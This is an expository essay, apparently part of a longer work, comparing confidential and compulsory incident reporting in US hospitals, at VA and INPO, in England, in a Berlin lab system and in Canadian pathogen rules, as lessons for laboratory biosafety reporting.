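According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the available data or act on recommendations. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, including that the FAA define close encounters objectively, promptly notify the pilots and operators involved in them, and publish a database of where they happen. Radar could supply the data whether or not anyone files a report, so publishing it need not discourage reporting, but laboratory near misses leave no comparable record.

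## What hospitals learned from running public and confidential systems together

Aviation keeps confidential reports of harmless events separate from public investigations of accidents. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) proposed a similar division for American hospitals, where preventable errors were killing tens of thousands of patients a year. Hospitals have since tried both kinds of reporting. Researchers can use patients' medical records to measure how much goes unreported, which is seldom possible in laboratories.

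### One system for deaths, another for near misses

The first of the institute's two systems would require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that resulted from medical care to their state, in a standard format. The state would work out which of these involved an error, follow up with the hospital and make the results public. The institute wanted an investigation before anything was made public, so that the published account would be accurate.

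The second system would be voluntary and confidential, and patients' lawyers would not be able to obtain its reports. It would collect reports of near misses and minor injuries, often directly from the nurses, doctors and pharmacists who saw them. The institute wanted the two systems run separately because one system cannot easily both hold hospitals to account and help them learn from their mistakes.

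This division was a compromise. Some members of the institute's committee wanted to protect all reports, since fear of lawsuits discourages people from admitting errors. Others thought the public had a right to know and that lawsuits were a legitimate way to hold people responsible. The committee sided with the second group on serious harm, where it thought hospitals' requests for confidentiality "seem inappropriate," and with the first on everything else. It also noted that regulators usually require reports of all serious events because these are "easy to identify and hard to conceal," a claim that later studies cast doubt on.

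Many hospital managers disliked the compulsory half of the system. Nancy Foster, a federal official working on the government's response, told Healthcare Risk Management, in *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers*, that the problem was the possibility that the information would become public, not the compulsion. *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary*, an article in a BMJ journal, objected to compulsion itself, arguing that people who have to report an error write mainly to protect themselves, so they leave out the details that would help others avoid it.

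The states' existing systems had not shown that compulsory reporting worked well. At least a third of states had such a system, and the Institute of Medicine interviewed officials in 13 of them. Colorado received only 17 reports in its first two years, but was receiving more than 1,000 ten years later. New York received about 20,000 a year. Few states looked for patterns across hospitals. Many said they lacked the money, and several complained that the reports contained too little information. The systems also made little information public. Some states posted information online, but only after taking official action against a hospital, and Florida could not release hospitals' names at all.

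The institute considered a national voluntary system modeled on ASRS and decided against it for the time being. Hospitals might send far more reports than pilots do, and no single team of analysts would understand surgery, drugs, equipment and intensive care equally well. The institute also expected the system to be very expensive. One alternative was to study a sample of hospitals closely, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had done for medical devices. The FDA trained staff at selected hospitals to recognize problems and responded quickly to their reports, and the reports increased in number and improved in quality.

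### What the 2005 law protects

When the Institute of Medicine wrote its report, state laws often protected a hospital's internal reviews of errors from lawsuits, but a hospital could lose that protection by sharing a review with anyone else. A report about a particular patient could help that patient's lawyer prove negligence. The institute explained that even a report without names could be useful in court, because it might show that the same device or procedure had injured other people. In Florida, a court let a woman who blamed her obstetrician for her child's injury obtain records of his other obese patients, with their names removed. Courts could also order the person who had filed a report to testify if the patient's lawyer could identify them.

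Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can now send reports to a patient safety organization, an outside body that combines reports from many hospitals and advises them on what to change. According to *Patient safety legislation removes reporting barriers*, the law gives this information full federal privilege, so it generally cannot be used in a lawsuit. Anyone who discloses it improperly can be fined. The Virginia hospital association explained in a briefing that a hospital might see a rare error only once and take it for bad luck, but an organization that receives reports from many hospitals can notice that the error keeps happening (VHHA, 2016).

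The law protects the report but not the underlying facts. A patient's lawyer can still obtain the patient's medical record and question witnesses. The institute had intended this, arguing that a patient should be no worse off in court than if the reporting system had never existed.

Congress did not create the compulsory half of the institute's plan, and a hospital's duty to report serious harm still depends largely on where it is. By October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia had compulsory systems, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The study counted the reports that hospitals had sent to outside bodies, but had to leave out those sent to patient safety organizations because the 2005 law keeps them confidential. That confidentiality encourages hospitals to report, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find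 out whether they do.

### England's safe space

England extended protection to the most serious cases, which the American institute wanted to keep public. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body to investigate failures of care without assigning blame. The body publishes its findings, but the act bars it from disclosing most of its evidence, including what staff say in interviews. Supporters call this a "safe space" and compare it with the protection British air accident investigators give witness statements. The High Court can order disclosure if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

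Patient groups, including the charity Action against Medical Accidents, objected that investigators might find out how someone had died but be unable to tell the family everything they knew. Families who had spent years trying to get the truth from a hospital had little reason to trust another closed process. The groups also feared that secrecy would weaken the duty of candour, which requires English health providers to tell patients or their families when care has gone seriously wrong.

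Investigators replied that staff would speak frankly only if their words could not be used against them. Families would still receive the findings, and the hospital would still have to give them the medical records and explain what had happened. This answers the objection only if the published findings include everything important the staff said, which families cannot check. Investigators also cannot easily prove that a witness would have stayed silent without the protection.

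### Two ways to report at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, tested whether staff would rather report to their employer or to an outsider. It set up a patient safety center in 1999 and let staff choose where to report. They could go to their hospital's patient safety manager, who would know their name but keep it confidential, or write to the NASA center that runs ASRS, which protected their names much as it does pilots'.

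Staff overwhelmingly chose to report to their own hospitals rather than to NASA, which suggests that fear of the employer was not the main obstacle to reporting. Reports to the internal system rose from 300 in 2000 to 75,000 in 2005 and 108,000 in 2008, while NASA received about one report for every 1,000 that the hospitals did, according to GAO. That would be roughly 100 a year at the 2008 volume. VA ended the NASA system in 2009 for budget reasons.

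One likely reason is that staff could see that internal reports got results. Each hospital chose teams that included frontline clinicians to find the causes of selected events and propose remedies. GAO found that taking part reduced clinicians' fear of blame, because they saw colleagues look for faults in a procedure instead of a person to punish. Pilots also have an incentive to report to NASA, because doing so may spare them a license suspension. GAO mentions no comparable waiver for VA staff, though it does mention rewards such as cafeteria coupons and plates of cookies.

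Hospital managers also worked hard to persuade staff to support the new system. At the most successful hospital GAO studied in 2004, they held more than 100 small meetings about it. They told the story of a plane crash that a first officer might have prevented by challenging the captain, and used it to discuss why nurses hesitate to challenge doctors. Staff could report to the patient safety manager without going through a supervisor. The hospital turned an early report about a painkiller and a dangerous drug in nearly identical packaging into a poster to encourage more reports. Even so, GAO found that the culture had begun to change at only three of the four hospitals it studied, and a quarter of the clinicians it surveyed did not understand what they were now supposed to report.

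The NASA system may still have been useful. GAO calls it a "safety valve" for people who felt unable to report to their own hospital, and 100 reports that nobody would otherwise have made could matter more than thousands about routine events. But GAO does not describe what the 100 reports contained, so it isn't clear whether they revealed anything the hospitals did not already know.

The VA's experience also suggests that legal protection alone does little to encourage reporting. A federal law had kept the department's quality reviews confidential for more than 15 years before the new system began, yet staff were used to reporting only the most serious events, such as suicides and operations on the wrong part of the body. Reporting grew after the VA added training, meetings and local investigations. In the commercial nuclear industry, workers report an estimated 400,000 concerns a year to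 their own plants even though those reports aren't confidential. The plants pass on 3,000 to 4,000 of the most serious to an industry body, without the workers' names.

### How much harm the systems record

The growth at the VA shows that staff reported more events, but not what share of all events they reported. The inspector general of the US health department has measured that share twice for Medicare patients. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), nurses and medical coders screened the records of 780 randomly chosen patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors then reviewed the flagged cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each event, and the hospitals answered for 293 of them.

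HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives more figures from that study.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
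| Share of Medicare patients harmed by care | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Recorded by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed by the hospital | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Recorded events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals seem to have improved, but the two studies counted slightly different things. The first covered incident reporting systems, including specialized ones for infections or drug errors. The second also included other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals had found 54 percent of its recorded events by reviewing medical records and 40 percent by monitoring patients in real time. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection rather than staff becoming more willing to report. Hospitals also answered the second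 study about five years after the events, compared with about two years for the first, so records may have gone missing.

Neither study measures how often people hide mistakes. Many of the harms were side effects or complications that nobody could have prevented. Doctors judged that better care would have prevented 43 percent of the harms in the 2018 data. Reviewers found all of the events in medical records, so staff had usually written down the signs of harm even if they never filed an incident report.

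Hospital managers were asked why staff had not reported the events of 2008. They said that staff probably did not think most of the unreported events were reportable. The events in this group made up 62 percent of all the events. Some involved no obvious error, some were expected side effects, and some happened so often that people had grown used to them. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train people to report it, while an infection develops over days.

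The remaining 25 percent of events were of kinds that staff usually reported. Managers suspected that people had been too busy or had assumed that a colleague would report the event. If staff had reported all of these, hospitals would have recorded 38 percent of the harm instead of 14 percent. The managers did not mention fear of punishment, but staff who were afraid may not have told them. Still, the managers' answers resemble those of the Belgian laboratory workers, who mostly thought their unreported accidents too minor to mention.

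The problem persisted in 2018. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff had not regarded 46 percent of the missed events as harm and could not distinguish another 20 percent from the patient's underlying illness. In 2012 the inspector general found that none of the 34 hospitals it interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report to the hospital's system. It recommended that two federal agencies draw up such a list, and both agreed. In 2025 it was still urging the agencies to help hospitals agree on what counts as harm.

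### Deaths that never reached the state

Serious events often went unreported, even though they might seem hard to conceal. Of the 18 events in the 2008 sample that killed or permanently disabled a patient, hospital staff had reported two. In four of the 16 unreported events, a patient bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs. Staff were no more likely to report serious harm in general than temporary harm.

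Hospitals could not tell states about adverse events they had not recognized. About 12 percent of the events in 2008 met a state's criteria for compulsory reporting, but hospitals reported only 1 percent of all events to the states. Hospitals had not internally identified most of the events that they were required to report but did not, so the inspector general concluded that they were probably overlooking events more often than withholding them, according to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*.

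In the 2018 sample, a second loss occurred when hospitals failed to report events they knew about. This time HHS OIG looked only at the 94 events that hospitals had recorded. State rules required hospitals to report eight of these, and they reported one. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death, including one in which a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. Hospitals reported four of the nine infections that Medicare required them to report. In some cases they had misread the criteria, and in others they could not tell whether anyone had sent a report.

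These numbers are too small to give a reliable national rate, and poor record-keeping could explain some of the missing reports. But a legal duty to report did not ensure that states learned even of deaths that hospitals had recorded. Hospitals also told patients about only roughly a third of the harm events in the 2018 sample, TechTarget reported.

### What protection and publicity changed

The two samples come close to a before-and-after test of the 2005 law, because the health department published its rules for patient safety organizations in November 2008, a month after the first group of patients left hospital. Hospitals recorded a larger share of harm ten years later, but in that decade they also adopted other ways of finding it, and federal attention to patient safety increased. A better test would compare hospitals that joined a patient safety organization early with similar ones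 that did not.

Evidence from drug safety suggests that removing the threat of punishment does not by itself produce enough reporting. The FDA has no power to discipline doctors who report suspected drug reactions, and reporting is voluntary. Yet the Institute of Medicine noted that experts believed doctors reported too little. Only about 10 percent of the roughly 235,000 reports the agency received each year came directly through its reporting program, mainly from practitioners, although other practitioners may have told the manufacturer instead. In one experiment, people who were paid to report drug reactions sent more reports, but only while the payments lasted.

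It is even harder to tell whether public reporting made patients safer. The share of Medicare patients harmed fell only from 27 to 25 percent in ten years, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. This doesn't show that publicity failed, because nearly half the states had no compulsory system, others released little about individual hospitals, and hospitals rarely submitted the reports that public disclosure depended on. A fair test would use medical records instead of hospitals' own reports to compare harm in states that named hospitals and states that did not.

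Both kinds of system also received many reports that changed nothing. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, from the federal agency for health care research, called how to use the data a harder question than whether to make reporting compulsory. Finding out what caused an event takes much more work than counting reports, and state officials often had no staff to do it. In 2008, the people responsible for patient safety in the hospitals studied could not see the information on a quarter of the reported events. Hospitals in the later study often decided not to investigate because they believed that the harm was unavoidable or that they had already fixed the cause. They were probably right sometimes, since not every side effect calls for a new policy. But a hospital that assumes an infection was unavoidable will not discover that handling catheters differently could have prevented it.

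Several systems collected reports of drug errors in the 1990s, but hospitals still kept concentrated potassium chloride on their wards. The drug can stop the heart, and patients continued to die from this well-known hazard. The institute warned that collecting reports without acting on them can be counterproductive, because people come to see reporting as a waste of time.

Medicare requires hospitals to analyze the causes of harm and take preventive action, and inspectors could enforce this. In 2012 the organizations that inspect most hospitals said they would not usually examine an incident reporting system unless they saw signs of a problem. In 2025 the HHS inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators make sure inspectors prioritize the requirement. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general's office lists it as closed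 in November 2025 without being carried out.

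## Proposals for a confidential reporting system for laboratories

At the October 2007 hearing on Texas A&M, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CDC and NIH, announced a task force on the oversight of high-containment laboratories. Members of Congress drew up their own plan before the task force reported. In July 2008, Representatives Jane Harman and Mike Rogers introduced the *Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act of 2008* in the US House. In February 2009, Senators Richard Burr and Edward Kennedy introduced the *Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act of 2009* in the Senate. Section 203, nearly identical in both bills, would have required HHS and the Agriculture Department to set up a system for laboratory staff to voluntarily report "incidents of concern."

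Neither bill became law. The Senate bill went to committee the day it was introduced and died there, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (2009). The last recorded action on a related House bill was its referral to a subcommittee on horticulture and organic agriculture. Both bills were mainly about renewing the select agent program, and the reporting system came in their final section, so their failure does not show that Congress considered and rejected the idea.

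In July 2009 an executive-branch group with members from 12 departments and agencies, the Trans-Federal Task Force on Optimizing Biosafety and Biocontainment Oversight (2009), also recommended a voluntary, non-punitive reporting system for research laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. In September 2010 GAO gave Congress a fuller design, based on research on reporting systems and experience in aviation, hospitals and nuclear power.

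Later proposals kept much of this outline. In 2014 the National Research Council recommended in *Safe Science* that academic chemistry laboratories adopt non-punitive reporting, and that the American Chemical Society and university associations run a shared anonymous system. In October 2015 the US government's *Enhancing Biosafety and Biosecurity* announced recommendations from two advisory groups, one of which, the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, wanted a voluntary, anonymous and non-punitive reporting system for research laboratories.

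A neuroscience department in Berlin built its own small reporting system, LabCIRS, which Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine*.

| | 2008 and 2009 bills | GAO | LabCIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A contractor that does not regulate laboratories | The laboratory or an outside body, whichever the worker prefers | The department |
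| Who may report | Laboratory personnel | Any worker, including cleaners and guards | Any member of the department |
| Which events count | "Incidents of concern" | Hazards, near misses and less serious accidents | Any error, including one that only spoils data |
| Protection | Anonymity as far as the law permits | Confidentiality, de-identification and incentives to report | Anonymity and no punishment |
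| Who receives the lessons | Laboratories generally, without details of the facility | All laboratories, through a central body | The department |

### Who should collect the reports

The bills followed the division of labor between the FAA and NASA. The contractor would have received reports, looked for trends and issued alerts, but had no authority to order corrections or begin enforcement. It would still have worked for HHS, which funds much of the research and regulates part of it, so some scientists might not have considered it neutral.

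GAO proposed letting workers choose whether to report incidents to their own laboratory or to an independent outside body. Several biosafety specialists insisted that reports should go to the laboratory, where people know the staff, the pathogens and the equipment. Workers there can also see the repairs that follow. But some laboratories have nobody qualified to analyze a report, and a biosafety officer who answers to the laboratory's management may find it hard to share an embarrassing lesson with outsiders. When Veterans Affairs hospitals offered the same choice, their staff overwhelmingly reported internally, which suggests that a laboratory system would depend mostly on internal reporting.

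NIH worried that a voluntary system would weaken the mandatory ones, because laboratory staff might conclude that all reporting was now optional or that a voluntary report also satisfied their legal duty. GAO replied that other industries run both kinds of system together and that clear instructions can prevent confusion. NIH's concern was still reasonable, because some of the hospitals that failed to report infections to Medicare could not tell whether anyone had sent the report. A second channel would give people one more reason to assume that somebody had.

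### The nuclear industry's exchange

Nuclear power companies set up their own organization to collect reports, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The entire US commercial nuclear industry joined within months of the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO is independent of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Workers report concerns to their own plants, which resolve most of them and pass on about one in a hundred to INPO. INPO analyzes these and sends warnings to all plants over a private network. An INPO representative told GAO that seeing corrections appear on this network was the key to getting workers to take part.

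The first reports to INPO were mostly about equipment. Workers found it easier to report a faulty valve than a colleague's mistake or their own, so INPO had to train them to report human error. It also hired people from the industry who could explain safety research in terms that plant staff would accept. A new laboratory system would probably also receive mostly equipment reports at first. One specialist told GAO that researchers already report equipment failures fairly often because they want the equipment fixed.

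INPO also checks whether plants are reporting. Its inspectors compare a plant's internal records with the reports it forwarded, and discuss any omissions with the managers. If a plant forwards fewer reports than it did the year before, the inspectors treat the drop as a possible sign that managers have stopped supporting reporting, not as evidence of greater safety. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, based partly on how well its reporting works. The score can affect insurance premiums and how closely the regulator supervises the plant. Managers of the best plants are recognized at an annual meeting, and plants with low scores get help from a team of experts.

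Under this arrangement, plants congratulate a worker for a "good catch," while a plant whose workers stop reporting may face higher costs. The arrangement also avoids the problem with nursing homes' published fall rates, because a plant cannot improve its score just by reporting fewer events.

Laboratories would find the nuclear industry's INPO system hard to copy. Nobody knows how many biological laboratories the United States has, and no agency is responsible for all of them. Nuclear companies also have an unusually strong interest in each other's safety. GAO quotes a description of their plants as "hostages of each other," since poor safety at one could damage the whole industry's future. A company that INPO expelled would pay more for insurance, lose accreditation for its training and face more scrutiny from its regulator. A scandal at one university may embarrass others, but it is unlikely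 to threaten a hospital laboratory in another state. NIH could create a comparable incentive by making participation a condition of its grants, though institutions' participation would then not be entirely voluntary.

INPO has had failures too. In 2002 corrosion made a pineapple-sized hole in the head of a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO had left plants to assess their own safety culture because it assumed they understood it well. Investigators found that a weak safety culture had contributed to the damage, and INPO then recommended making regular assessments a permanent requirement.

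### Which laboratories and which events

The task force proposed its system only for research at biosafety levels 3 and 4, although it noted that its recommendations could be useful elsewhere. Such a system would probably have missed the meningitis deaths of 2000, because the victims worked at a hospital and a state public health laboratory and handled a bacterium suited to level 2.

GAO saw advantages in covering as many laboratories as possible, because different kinds of laboratories share many practices and could learn from each other. HHS wanted separate designs for clinical and research laboratories. Their work does differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, a hospital technician may not know which organism is in a sample until the test is finished, while a researcher usually knows from the start. But a splash or a leaking tube can happen in either place, so separate reporting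 forms might make more sense than separate systems.

GAO would let anyone in a laboratory report directly, including animal handlers, cleaners and security guards. Laboratories have traditionally sent reports up through supervisors so that an exposed worker gets medical care quickly. But at each step, someone decides whether the event is worth passing on and adds their own interpretation. Workers would still tell their supervisors about possible exposures, but could also send their own account to the reporting system. Direct reporting matters most in universities, where students may have to start laboratory work before they have had enough safety training and may not feel able to object.

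Many of the specialists GAO interviewed struggled to think of reportable events other than infections, so a technician could hardly be expected to pick the right category from a menu. GAO therefore recommended that workers describe events in their own words, online or by post, and that analysts classify the reports later. ASRS works this way, and its staff have developed about 1,200 codes for classifying reports.

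HHS predicted that reports without a fixed format would be unintelligible, repetitive and useless for statistics. An expert at NASA disagreed, telling GAO that a form full of fixed questions cannot capture a problem its designers did not foresee. People also classify the same event differently. In one hospital study, nurses counted giving a drug late as an error and pharmacists did not. NASA's expert has the better argument if the aim is to discover hazards. HHS was right that the reports would not yield reliable accident rates, but no voluntary system can, however its form is designed.

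GAO also wanted reports of hazards that had not yet caused an incident. For example, laboratory workers once commonly sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth. Most of the time nothing happened, but some people became infected, and laboratories eventually recognized the practice as a hazard. A system limited to accidents would have received a report only when somebody noticed swallowing the liquid or fell ill. In early studies, as many as 80 percent of reported laboratory-acquired infections could not be traced to a particular incident, so waiting for an obvious accident would miss the causes of many infections.

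To keep such a low threshold from overwhelming the staff, GAO suggested raising it as workers learn what is useful, or focusing on one type of hazard at a time. Nuclear plants deal with the problem by handling most reports themselves. ASRS, which receives reports directly, has lacked the money to analyze all of them in detail.

### Why the agencies resisted

Alongside its plan for all laboratories, GAO recommended that CDC and the Agriculture Department consider lowering the threshold for compulsory reports on select agents, offering limited immunity, and making more use of the reports. Making more use of them meant sharing lessons with laboratories abroad, identifying places that did not report, and evaluating whether the system worked.

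HHS rejected the first recommendation because it thought the existing threshold produced enough information and a lower one would burden laboratories. The law required laboratories to report only actual releases, but CDC already urged them to report accidents that might have caused one. GAO answered that reports below the threshold could be voluntary, and that people would be more likely to report a doubtful case if they did not have to decide whether it qualified. The dispute over antibody tests at Texas A&M shows how important that decision can be.

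HHS also rejected limited immunity, saying that it had no legal authority to offer it and knew of no analysis showing that immunity would encourage reporting. As an alternative, it offered its inspector general's hotline, which it had opened in April 2010 to anonymous reports about select agents. GAO pointed out that the law sets only maximum fines, so the department is free to fine a laboratory less if it has reported properly.

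The two sides were partly talking about different things. Pilots who report to ASRS can escape a fine or suspension altogether, but GAO said it was suggesting only that HHS might reduce its penalties, not waive them. A modest reduction would probably achieve little, because under Kaplow and Shavell's rule the penalty should be cut almost to zero when detection is unlikely. It also would not remove the fear of extra inspections. CDC could not have promised lower fines on its own, because it refers violations to the inspector general, who decides on the fines. HHS was right that nobody had tested immunity in laboratories, but a trial with minor violations could have supplied the evidence it said was missing.

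HHS accepted part of the third recommendation. It agreed to look for laboratories that were not reporting, but said the select agent program had no authority over foreign laboratories and should not be responsible for helping them. GAO replied that sharing lessons does not involve regulation, and that another part of CDC could do it.

The Agriculture Department formally agreed with all three recommendations, but its detailed reply raised much the same objections. It considered the threshold low enough, said it lacked the authority to offer immunity, and argued that training in high-risk areas would work at least as well at a fraction of the cost. It also argued that the 14 meningitis cases CDC had uncovered showed how rare such infections were, but CDC had found them through an appeal to email lists, which could not establish how many others there had been.

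HHS's stronger objection to the national system was that, in NIH's view, the government probably already had enough data in two sets of compulsory reports, one on select agents and the other on recombinant DNA. The two programs did not share their reports or analyze them together. NIH proposed doing that first and then deciding whether a new system was worth its cost. This would have been cheap and could have started without a new law, but it would have produced few reports of near misses and none from the many laboratories outside both programs.

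A year earlier, the task force that HHS chaired jointly with the Agriculture Department had recommended a new voluntary system and a central group to analyze its reports together with the compulsory ones. HHS had also told GAO in 2009 that learning about releases in laboratories without select agents would require a separate mechanism. By August 2010, HHS was asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere. That was a fair question, and GAO did not fully answer it. GAO's assignment was to work out how to design a system, not whether to build one. It cited research and industry experts who believed that the benefits of reporting systems can far exceed their costs, but it did not estimate either for laboratories.

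### How much a small field can keep confidential

The bills provided for anonymity only "to the extent permitted by law." Unlike the 2005 act that protects hospitals' reports, section 203 contained no exemption from public records requests or court orders. Unless an existing exemption applied, a journalist or a lawyer might have been able to obtain what a worker told the contractor.

Even strong legal protection can fail. Federal law shielded select agent reports from public requests, but after CDC gave some to Congress, information identifying institutions reached the press. CDC responded by removing identifying details from the forms it sent to Congress and setting up a reading room with controlled access. In aviation, four major airlines left a voluntary reporting program after courts forced the disclosure of some of its records, but later rejoined. Because of such risks, GAO recommended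 removing identifying information, as NASA does, in addition to protecting it by law.

Removing names from incident reports protects people less in a small field, where colleagues can often work out who was involved from the pathogen and the procedure. Biosafety staff at one university told GAO that they publish incident reports online without naming the people or the laboratories. Researchers who worked on agriculture had worried about retaliation from groups opposed to their research, and the anonymity gives them some protection from strangers.

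Leaving out the pathogen would make the people involved harder to identify, but it could also make the report less useful. Other laboratories can act on a warning about a loose breathing hose without knowing which virus was in the room, but they cannot do much with a warning about an easily missed early symptom unless they know the disease. A central body could wait until it had several similar reports and describe them together, though this would delay the warning and would not work for a rare pathogen.

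Since colleagues will often guess who sent a report, the response of the worker's own institution matters a great deal. At the university that publishes its reports, researchers at first feared that the biosafety office would use the reports to damage their careers. Its biosafety staff say this fear faded as people saw reports lead to improvements instead of punishment. Section 203 did not help with that fear because, unlike Danish and European aviation law, it did not forbid employers to punish someone for reporting, and the contractor could not have promised on a supervisor's behalf that there would be no punishment.

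Anonymous reports would avoid some of these problems, but GAO did not think them ideal for laboratories. Biosafety specialists said they often understood an incident differently after talking to the person who had reported it. Anonymity also prevents follow-up with the sender about what happened next, and GAO considered that feedback essential to keeping people interested. Some systems give each sender a number for following a report's progress, but a person nervous enough to want anonymity may not trust the number.

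GAO also described benefits that might persuade scientists to take part. Some safety rules are expensive and slow down research, and nobody has good evidence on whether they prevent accidents. A large collection of reports could help laboratories argue for necessary rules and against useless ones, which might appeal to researchers who associate biosafety staff mainly with paperwork.

### An anonymous system in Berlin

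The department that built LabCIRS, at Berlin's university hospital, the Charité, has about 100 students, researchers and technicians. It first put printed error forms in all its laboratories, because the quality standard it had adopted required a way to identify errors. Staff filled in very few. When Dirnagl and colleagues asked why, they found that staff mainly feared punishment, since the forms did not guarantee anonymity.

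In early 2014 the department replaced the forms with a web page that any computer on its internal network could open. A report then goes through these steps:

1. The sender describes the event in German or English, without giving a name, and can attach a photograph.
2. The system emails a reviewer, who rates the risk and deals with anything urgent.
3. A group of scientists, students and technicians discusses each report at a monthly meeting and agrees on a remedy.
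4. The department hears about the event and the remedy at a weekly meeting and in a monthly email, if the sender has agreed to share the report.

Typical reports described cuts from sharp objects, mislabeled chemicals, mixed-up groups of experimental animals and data that an instrument failed to save. In a cartoon illustrating the process, a researcher confuses two faintly labeled bottles and ruins an experiment, and the group responds by giving the labels different colors.

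Staff sent one or two reports a month, and all of them led to some action. Analyzing, discussing and communicating a report took about 40 minutes in total. At first, about half of the senders asked the quality team not to share their reports. By mid-2016, no sender had refused sharing for more than a year. Dirnagl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing trust. That seems plausible, but people who remained worried may have stopped reporting, and nobody can check this because the system is anonymous.

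In an anonymous survey, about half of the users who responded said they had reported an error, while the others only read about errors. Technicians and laboratory managers were the largest groups among those who reported, which makes sense because they do much of the practical work. But this also means the department heard less from its students and senior scientists.

The change from paper to the web suggests that anonymity matters, since staff had named its absence as the main problem. But the new system was also easier to reach and alerted a reviewer at once, so anonymity may not be the only reason for the improvement. One or two reports a month from 100 people is also a low rate. If each person made just one reportable mistake a year, the system would capture 12 to 24 percent of them.

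Dirnagl and colleagues are convinced that LabCIRS made their laboratory safer, but they built the system and work in the department that uses it, and they acknowledge that its effect is hard to measure. They argue that a controlled experiment is impossible. An experiment would be difficult in one department, but a large university could introduce such a system in randomly chosen laboratories a year before the others and compare how many workers in each group needed treatment for injuries. The trial would not count minor errors, and it would need many laboratories because serious injuries might otherwise be too rare to reveal a difference.

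LabCIRS also had an easier task than a national system would. Its users mostly risked embarrassment or a spoiled experiment, not a federal investigation into a dangerous pathogen. The reviewers worked in the same department and could inspect a badly labeled shelf without knowing who had reported it. An office in Washington could not do that, so follow-up calls matter more in a national system. The software is free, and the Berlin results support local reporting as a cheap first step, but they do not show that laboratories would share their mistakes with each other.

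### When secrecy protects a negligent laboratory

Suppose three technicians at one laboratory had separately told the contractor about the same broken safety cabinet. The contractor could have warned laboratories about the fault, but it could not have ordered this one to repair the cabinet or included information about a specific facility in its reports. Section 203 did not say who would make sure the cabinet was fixed. A regulator could have done so, but telling the regulator might have exposed the technicians and discouraged others from reporting.

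Aviation deals with part of this problem by denying confidentiality to reports of accidents and crimes. A laboratory system could similarly exclude deliberate violations from its protection and leave confirmed exposures to the compulsory systems. GAO intended voluntary reports to supplement the compulsory reports on select agents, not to replace them. The bills were less clear, because they directed the two departments to consider integrating voluntary and compulsory reporting. Analyzing the two kinds of report together, as the task force proposed, need not weaken enforcement. But if serious accidents were reported only to a contractor with no regulatory powers, a negligent laboratory could avoid investigation by filing a confidential report.

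A confidential system might not have ended the concealment at Texas A&M. The biosafety officer already knew about the brucellosis infection, and a university that had failed to report it as the law required was unlikely to report it voluntarily. One of its scientists could have written to an outside body, but if that body had kept the report confidential, neither CDC nor the public would have learned of the university's failure to report, which Edward Hammond's requests exposed.

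INPO's inspections come closest to filling this gap, because inspectors look for reports that a plant should have sent. But INPO does not disclose plants' scores, its evaluations are generally not public, and regulators read some of its reports without taking copies. People who live near a nuclear plant must trust INPO and the regulator to act on what they know. Section 203 would have required similar trust from a laboratory's neighbors, but it did not provide for inspections or require the contractor to publish how many reports it received or how many led to a repair.

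## Publishing incident data by rule in Canada and the United States

Canada has had a compulsory confidential reporting system for laboratories since December 2015, but Congress never created one in the United States. Canadian laboratories report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which publishes yearly totals and causes without naming any laboratory. In the United States, NIH proposed in August 2026 that institutions post their incident reports online under their own names. Both are forms of publication by rule, in which a law or funding condition makes information public without anyone having to request it.

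### What Canadian laboratories must report

Canada sorts pathogens into four risk groups, and a laboratory that handles anything from group 2 upward generally needs a federal license. The requirement applies to hospitals, universities, companies and government laboratories, regardless of who funds the work. It therefore covers many diagnostic laboratories that US rules on recombinant DNA and select agents largely leave out.

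Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) requires a license holder to inform the health minister "without delay" of an accidental release, a missing pathogen, or an incident that may have caused disease. Workers must inform the license holder just as promptly. Failing to do either is an offense, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Incident Reporting Threshold Shift*. The agency can put a notice on the laboratory's record, suspend its license, or refer the case for prosecution.

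The law also protects people who report, though less than Danish aviation law does. Except in some cases, prosecutors cannot use a report against the person who made it. Until March 2026, the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2015) made an exception only for cases about false or misleading information. Parliament has since added another for allegations of "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's safety. The protection covers only criminal proceedings, so it does not stop the agency from suspending a license or an employer from disciplining a technician.

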